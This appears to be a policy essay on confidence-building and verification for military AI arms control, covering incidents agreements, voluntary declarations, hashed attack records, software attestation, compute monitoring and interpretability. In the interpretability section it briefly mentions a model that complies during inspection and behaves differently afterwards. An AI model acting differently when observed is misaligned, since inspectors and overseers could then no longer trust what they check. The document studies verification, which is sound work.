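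Deciding what to include in a report is harder. If A tells B that A's boats mistake flares for missiles, B learns how to provoke them. A could repair the fault before describing it, or report only that a bright light had confused a sensor. The vaguer report protects A's boats but may not give B's engineers enough detail to find the same fault in their own. The two sides could send a brief message quickly to prevent escalation, then a fuller technical report once the repair is complete.

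The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could serve the first purpose. Neither government has published rules on which military events, if any, they must report through it, so outsiders can't judge whether either side is using it properly.

### What governments have adopted or proposed

The measures that have attracted governments mostly concern principles, and few of them specify behaviour that another state could watch:

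| Measure | What it asks of states | Support by late 2026 | What others can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement (2021 proposal) | Rules for unmanned systems near other forces | No state has adopted it | Distances, signals and shots |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Legal reviews, testing, training and a way to switch systems off | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Published policies, but rarely practice |
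| Military AI summit in Spain (2026) | Responsible use under human authority | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China | Very little |
| US-Chinese nuclear statement (2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both countries; no public withdrawal | Almost nothing |
| UN exchanges (June 2026) | Discussion only | Open to UN members | No commitment to check |
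| British compact (November 2026 proposal) | Human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks | Britain plans to seek support in 2027 | Depends on the text |

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is the most detailed of the voluntary texts that states have endorsed. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), the Biden administration released it in February 2023 and hoped to define irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail" than a summit statement from the same week. Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* that 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023. The first version also promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the version those states endorsed dropped that clause.

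CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) calls the declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus, but notes that it is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed regulatory framework. The American record since then shows how little it constrains. The declaration calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, yet in 2025 the Pentagon ordered deep cuts to its independent testing office. Nobody can show that the cuts violated the declaration, because it sets no minimum number of testers or trials. The United States doesn't appear to have withdrawn formally, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to the help the declaration's supporters gave one another as work "previously done".

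The summits on responsible military AI have lost support from the most important states. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the next text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine did, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* (2026). Delegates cited in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that middle powers should continue anyway and use the summits to train smaller armed forces. That could prevent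 some accidents, but it wouldn't help American and Chinese captains understand each other.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can inspect the other's command system, so each must trust the other to comply. Horowitz and Scharre, who had suggested such a pledge among all the nuclear powers, think cheating would matter relatively little, because most states would sign only if they already planned to keep humans in charge. By the same reasoning, the Biden-Xi statement probably changed little, though it would still be useful if it discouraged a later government from automating its response. However, it doesn't mention the software that warns leaders of an attack or advises them how to respond, and a human decision based on a false warning would comply with it.

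Some states might see a disadvantage in ruling out automation, because a leader who is confident that retaliation will happen automatically has less need to launch on an uncertain warning. This was part of the logic of Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system. But the argument holds only if an automatic system never responds to a false alarm itself.

The UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 produced no commitments, but they covered military AI in general, including decision-support systems. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions and asked states to disclose the role AI plays in their use of force.

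Britain's proposal is newer and less certain. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The proposal concerns AI in general, so other governments could easily accept it while exempting their armed forces. Independent checks and disclosure of incidents would be a real advance on the summit texts if they applied to the military. Britain would have to persuade the United States, China and Russia, G20 members that have avoided firmer commitments elsewhere.

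### Groundwork for treaties, or a substitute

Supporters of small steps argue that these make larger ones possible. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) finds that successful agreements often build on earlier ones, as the cluster munition ban probably did on the landmine ban. Cold War Europe is a closer parallel. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice period and accepted inspections that a host could not refuse. Four years later, NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that limited each side to 20,000 tanks. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 may explain more of this progress than the earlier notifications do, but by 1990 officers had years of practice at counting and visiting each other's forces, which negotiators could build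 on.

Confidence-building measures do not always lead to binding limits. The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) lasted for decades and earned the trust of the US and Soviet navies, yet it never led to a treaty limiting their surface fleets. In *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (2003), Chai, a Taiwanese naval officer, regards the agreement as proof that confidence-building is a workable alternative to traditional arms control. He attributes its success partly to simple rules and a lack of publicity. Privacy helped officers admit mistakes, but it also left the public with little information it could use to demand stronger measures.

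Critics worry that governments choose voluntary measures to avoid binding ones. Human Rights Watch objects that the language of "responsibility" in the declarations is imprecise and can obscure both existing legal duties and the need for new rules. Horowitz and Scharre, who favour confidence-building, acknowledge that a broad code of conduct might reduce momentum towards further cooperation. American policy gave the critics' worry some support. In 2021 the United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and proposed a non-binding code instead, and in 2023 it issued the Political Declaration.

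Later events fit less well with the suspicion that voluntary texts are mainly a way to avoid a treaty. Austria and Belgium endorsed the declaration and still pressed for a binding treaty in November 2026. The United States rejected both binding rules and the latest summit declaration, though it would have had good reason to keep signing voluntary texts if that were their main purpose. Lawfare describes the opposite cause and effect, with confidence-building measures re-emerging because treaties had become politically difficult.

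An incidents agreement would give later negotiators more to work with than the Political Declaration has. It would produce a shared definition of an unmanned vessel, officers who knew whom to call and several years of complaints about specific behaviour, whereas the Declaration has produced a list of principles that states interpret for themselves. The Geneva experts due to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 could make good use of that definition and experience. Two navies could start on an incidents agreement without waiting for the other 126 members of the convention to agree.

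## What technical research adds to the verification of arms control

A state that gives up a weapon wants to know whether its rivals have given it up too. Engineers have helped answer that question for missiles and warheads, which inspectors can count and measure. Autonomous weapons are harder to check because the banned feature may be a setting in the software. The most promising method is to check how an army has used its weapons rather than establish beforehand what they can do, but it is still mainly a proposal.

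### What an inspector has to establish

Suppose two countries agree that a person must order every attack by an armed drone. An inspector arrives at an air base in one of them and finds 40 drones, each with a camera, a radio and a computer. To confirm that the country is keeping the agreement, the inspector needs to know whether it has drones elsewhere, what the software on these 40 can do, and whether the same software will be running the next time they fly.

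Serial numbers and surprise visits help verify the number of drones. Checking what their software can do requires reading code that the army keeps secret or running tests, which can easily miss a function that only a password unlocks. Even a perfect answer could be out of date the same day if the software is changed. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be a setting on a drone that otherwise needs a remote operator. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself.

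The two countries also have to agree on what they are banning. Kendall (2026), a former US Air Force secretary and human rights lawyer, doubts that this is possible in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*. He notes that an exemption for defensive weapons would cover an air defence system that can shoot down an airliner, and he thinks degrees of autonomy are no easier to tell apart than defensive and offensive weapons. Requiring a person to order every attack avoids some of these difficulties, but negotiators would still have to decide whether an operator who picks out a truck has ordered the attack if the drone loses contact and steers itself for the last few hundred metres.

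States don't always insist on verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions, for example, rely on members' own reports and have no routine inspections. But a state is less likely to accept this for a weapon that could decide a war.

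### How neutrons told one missile from another

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres was above the limit. Both travelled on trucks, and the Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases. One factory made both, according to The Moscow Times (2012), and American officials worried that the Soviet Union could hide a banned SS-20 inside the canister of the slightly larger SS-25.

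The Soviet SS-20 missile carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the missile's canister, so a detector outside can distinguish one warhead from three. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union used this in inspections. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types of missile at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Inspectors later measured the outside of each canister at a converted base and compared the result with the 1989 benchmark. If the two differed by more than 50 per cent, the hosts had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened.

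Opening one canister at random guarded against tricks that the detector might miss, such as removing two warheads from an SS-20 before a visit. By itself, this would have been a weak check, because if one of nine canisters at a base held an SS-20, inspectors would have found it on only 11 per cent of visits. The detector let them check all nine within their 24-hour limit.

The method worked because nobody could change the number of warheads by changing software. Both sides recorded the same measurements, and they had agreed beforehand what readings a genuine SS-25 should produce. The readings also revealed little about how the warheads worked. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the same equipment under two further nuclear treaties, START and New START, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

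The detector had a narrow use, however. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from the Sandia laboratory, describes it as the treaty's only verification measure that dealt with nuclear components. Inspectors mostly counted missiles and watched them being destroyed. Good instruments also couldn't prevent the treaty's collapse in 2019. Inspections had ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile.

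### Why states refuse inspections

An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, an agreement lasts only if the chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating and the information inspectors gain doesn't shift the balance of power too far. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

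As a simplified example, suppose a state gains 6 from cheating if nobody notices and loses 4 if somebody does. It then expects to gain from cheating if the chance of detection is below 60 per cent. If the agreement is worth 3 to the state, it will refuse any inspection that exposes secrets worth more than 3.

| What inspectors see | Chance of detecting cheating | Cost of the secrets exposed | Result |
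|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 20% | 0 | The state cheats |
| All the targeting software | 90% | 5 | The state refuses the inspection |
| Sealed records, opened later | 70% | 1 | The agreement can last |

Engineers can help by inventing methods like the one in the last row, which raise the chance of detection without exposing much. The neutron detector did this for missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. Agreement became possible once both sides thought narrower inspections would reveal little of military value.

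Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in other periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and journalists could see the work. They failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Verifying a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had in reserve. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces even though it had no weapons hidden there, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

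Military AI resembles the aircraft of the 1920s more than the battleships, because civilian and military versions share the same chips and methods. Switching between them can be even quicker than it was with aircraft. An inspector who studied an army's target-recognition software could also learn how to disguise trucks from it.

### Limits on what outsiders can see

A treaty can avoid the need to inspect software by limiting something inspectors can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Inspectors would look for guns, bomb bays and underwing weapon mounts. Cold War treaties used the same approach when they banned whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones.

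Inspecting for a ban on all armed drones is the most mature method, since inspectors have counted and measured weapons for decades. But armies would have to give up a lot, because the ban would cover remotely operated drones as well as autonomous ones. Altmann would prefer a complete ban but thinks it is too late, as around 40 countries already own armed drones. A state could evade the ban by keeping unarmed drones in one building and the weapons and fittings in another. It could also use civilian drones, which soldiers can quickly arm.

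States could instead limit visible behaviour, such as by setting the distances that unmanned boats would have to keep under the proposed incidents agreement. But a boat's compliance in peacetime doesn't show what it would do after a software update. The approach also doesn't work for AI that outsiders can't observe, such as a program that advises leaders on whether to use nuclear weapons.

### Sealed records of who ordered an attack

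In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that inspectors should check attacks after they happen. Altmann has since explained the idea in more detail.

When an operator orders a drone to fire, a recorder at the control station stores what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the names of the operator and commander. A second recorder on the drone stores the launch and its time. The army keeps both recordings, and software immediately computes a short code, called a hash, from each. Changing even one bit of a recording would change its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash. The control station also sends its hash to the drone, which stores it as evidence that the two were in contact.

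An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, it asks for some of them and recomputes their hashes. If the new hashes match the old ones, nobody has altered those recordings since the army sealed them.

The organisation could check a sample of attacks rather than all of them. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 drone attacks in a year and lets software choose the target in 1 per cent of them. A random sample of 300 records would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these attacks. If software chose the target in only ten of the 10,000 attacks, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. Inspectors could improve on random sampling by asking about suspicious cases, such as a drone that reacted faster than a person could, or a swarm that split into more groups than the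 available operators could control.

A matching hash proves only that a recording has not changed. An army could still stage the recording, for example by filming an operator pressing a button after the software had already chosen the target. It could also use drones that keep no records. Wreckage might reveal an autonomous attack because, as Kallenborn notes, a drone with no way of receiving commands very probably attacked by itself. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a drone that can receive commands may have attacked without receiving any.

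In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann accept that some cheating would go undetected, but argue that routine inspections and intelligence would reveal any violation large enough to threaten another state's security. This claim is plausible for a fleet of thousands of autonomous drones, which an army would have to test and train with, but less plausible for software that an army keeps in reserve and installs when a war begins.

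The scheme also can't show that the operator exercised any judgement. An officer who approved every target after a glance would still leave a perfect record of human control. Negotiators could set a minimum review time or require the operator to view certain evidence, and the recordings would show whether the operator had complied.

Armies already record many remotely controlled attacks, and hashing is standard technology. But Altmann wrote in 2024 that the complete system still needed development, simulations and a systematic study of how states might cheat. As of late 2026, no army appears to have adopted it for use under an agreement.

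### Proof of which software ran

Cryptography could also help inspectors check software without reading it. When a drone's computer starts up, a security chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. An inspector compares the signed hash with the hash of an approved version, and the two would differ if even one line of code had changed.

Inspectors could use related techniques to check how many drones a state has and where it keeps them. In 1990, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed something similar for NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). A state can write down what each base holds, add a long random number to each entry so that nobody can guess the entry from its hash, and hand over only the hashes. When inspectors choose a base, the state reveals that entry alone. It can't rewrite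 the entry after learning which base the inspectors have picked, and the inspectors learn nothing about the other entries.

A signed hash from a drone's security chip identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Someone still has to examine the approved version, perhaps by testing it in a room that both sides control. A state could also install a second computer that the chip doesn't monitor, or extract the chip's key and sign false reports. These tricks are hard to rule out because the drone's owner can take it apart in private.

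Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would monitor weapons continuously and report any change in the software. They warn that a routine update just before a conflict could set off an alarm and convince a rival that the other side was cheating. Engineers could instead build the required code into a chip so that nobody could alter it, but the army would then have to replace the chip to fix a fault in the code.

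Phones and many computer chips already check their own software at start-up. These checks protect the owner against hackers. To verify a treaty, they would have to give a foreign government convincing evidence that the owner was not cheating, and nobody has yet shown that they can do this on a weapon.

### Monitoring of computing power

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could check what such chips are doing. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres were doing the work their owners declared, and that there were no secret data centres.

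Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Security features in the chips could log the chips' activity, devices attached to the cables could record data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. The other three layers are a whistleblower programme, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation and the layers were independent, the six together would have an 88 per cent chance. The real figure could be lower, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and some of the intelligence work at once.

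The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. It might help to verify rules on the language models that armed forces use for planning or ranking targets, but a drone's image classifier needs far less computing power. Efficiency gains widen this gap. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, which works out to a reduction of about 4,000 times. An army could also adapt a model that someone else had trained, using few chips of its own.

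Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the amount of computing power may predict danger better in military AI than in AI generally, and propose experiments to test this hypothesis. It seems to fit small drones poorly, since a cheap drone can be deadly without a large model.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices did not exist when they wrote in July 2025. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is fairly optimistic about the long term. It concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. This would include developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets and setting up an incomplete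 system that states could quickly extend if they found the political will.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the internal parts of a neural network, might one day let inspectors check what a model would do, rather than who made it or where it ran. They could look for signs that a drone's software can select people as targets, or that an AI military adviser tends to recommend escalation.

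Researchers may find a feature that responds to people, but with current methods, failing to find one doesn't prove that the network lacks it. The owner would also have to give inspectors access to the network, which is among its most valuable secrets and easy to copy. A state could evade the check by showing inspectors one model and using another. Fujimoto and Benz also raise the possibility that a model would comply during an inspection and behave differently afterwards.

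Interpretability is the least mature of these methods for arms control, though engineers already use it to look for faults. Fujimoto and Benz write that it cannot yet provide evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept as conclusive. If two teams of researchers disagree about what part of a network does, they have no agreed instrument to settle the question, whereas American and Soviet inspectors could settle an argument over a neutron count by measuring again.

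### When arms control succeeds

Verification is only one of the conditions for successful arms control that Lamberth and Scharre draw from history. They divide them into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how useful states think a weapon is, compared with how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising they think it is. States have mostly given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive, because nuclear weapons are much more valuable to them.

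The feasibility of arms control depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it, whether they can check on each other, and how many of them have to take part. An 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters in 1915 and claim it had not broken the rule. In August 1940, German bombers that had flown off course hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both countries soon abandoned their restraint in bombing cities.

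Autonomous weapons currently meet few of these conditions. Many armies expect them to be very useful, their definition is disputed, and dozens of countries could build them. Better verification would not change any of that. A state that wants autonomous drones because jamming defeats its remotely operated ones would still want them even if inspectors could detect every one.

Besides helping with verification, engineers can help prevent accidental violations. The London example shows that accidents can destroy an agreement that both sides want to keep. A drone that reliably stays within its permitted area is less likely to break a rule by mistake.

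Lamberth and Scharre argue that fear of retaliation matters more than legal form. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This makes false accusations dangerous, so a verification method that often mistook remote control for autonomy could end an agreement that nobody had broken.

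### Whether AI can be counted and capped

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI. They argue that arms control depends on capping and counting weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology with nothing comparable to count. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no change. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, and want the United States to restrict its rivals' access to chips, manufacturing tools and expertise instead. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

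Dodge and Hochberg are right about general-purpose models. A limit on how many a country may own would mean nothing, because the country can copy a model in minutes. Their argument is weaker for weapons, because states can count armed drones, and Gubrud and Altmann's scheme checks individual attacks, so it doesn't depend on how many models an army has. Dodge and Hochberg also rely on chips being scarce and traceable enough for export controls, although they admit that smugglers get around the present ones. If a government can track chips well enough to deny them to a rival, inspectors may be able to use some of the same information.

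Better technology can show that a state has cheated, but other governments still have to decide what to do about it. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, for example, but failed to enforce it.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is a bad fit for traditional arms control. They place it in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses are so similar and so widespread that inspections would expose too much. They propose that leading states and companies make military AI easier to recognise, for example with special chips, digital watermarks or decision records that inspectors can audit.

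In the past, technical choices have made weapons easier to recognise. Early long-range missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites, but by the 1970s the superpowers were putting missiles in underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground. They chose silos to protect the missiles from attack, so they needed no treaty to keep the two apart. An AI watermark would give an army no such benefit. A state that wanted to cheat could leave it out, and inspectors would then have to prove that an unmarked system was military. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan works only if any advantage gained in secret would be small and short-lived.

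### Who should do the research

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and employed the people who understood them, but private companies are developing the most advanced AI. Diplomats can't write a rule against a dangerous capability that nobody has defined or knows how to measure. Besides verification tools, Fujimoto and Benz want research on how rival states' AI systems could cooperate and how to notice when people are gradually losing control of military decisions.

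They acknowledge that inspections can expose weaknesses, and that some scholars think arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal verification system, partly because so much biological research has both civilian and military uses, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. They argue that these difficulties make the work more urgent. That urgency is a reason to find out early which verification methods are feasible, though it doesn't make any of them feasible.

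There is a strong case for involving AI researchers, because they know how models fail and how somebody might disguise one, but a less convincing case for letting them lead. Recording attacks and protecting chips against tampering are mainly problems for specialists in cryptography, hardware and weapons. The neutron detector succeeded partly because negotiators had already agreed that it only had to show whether a canister held one warhead or three. AI researchers working without diplomats and officers could easily perfect a method of checking something that no treaty requires.

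### Which methods are useful without a treaty

Armies could use several of these methods now, for their own reasons:

| Method | Value to one army | Value between rivals without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed records of attacks | Shows who or what caused a wrongful strike | Supports a claim that a shot was accidental |
| Proof of which software ran | Confirms that troops have the version that testers approved | Small, unless the rivals share test results |
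| Limits on visible behaviour | Fewer collisions and mistaken shots | Makes unusual behaviour easier to notice |
| Monitoring of computing power | Protects its own data centres | Helps to estimate a rival's progress and to police chip exports |
| Interpretability | Finds some faults before deployment | Very small at present |

Sealed records are the most useful contribution. They would give investigators reliable evidence even if no foreign inspector ever saw it. Armies could extend them to decision-support systems by recording what the software recommended and what the officer saw before approving it. Legislators could then ask how often officers rejected a recommendation, or how long they spent on each one. Armies that fear embarrassment or prosecution may resist keeping these records, so governments would probably have to require them.

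Altmann suggests that rivals could use the records as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. If an unmanned boat fired on a foreign frigate by mistake, its owner could send the hashes to the intermediary within minutes and release the recordings later. The frigate's government could then check that nobody had invented the explanation afterwards. But it would still have to decide whether to return fire before seeing the recordings.
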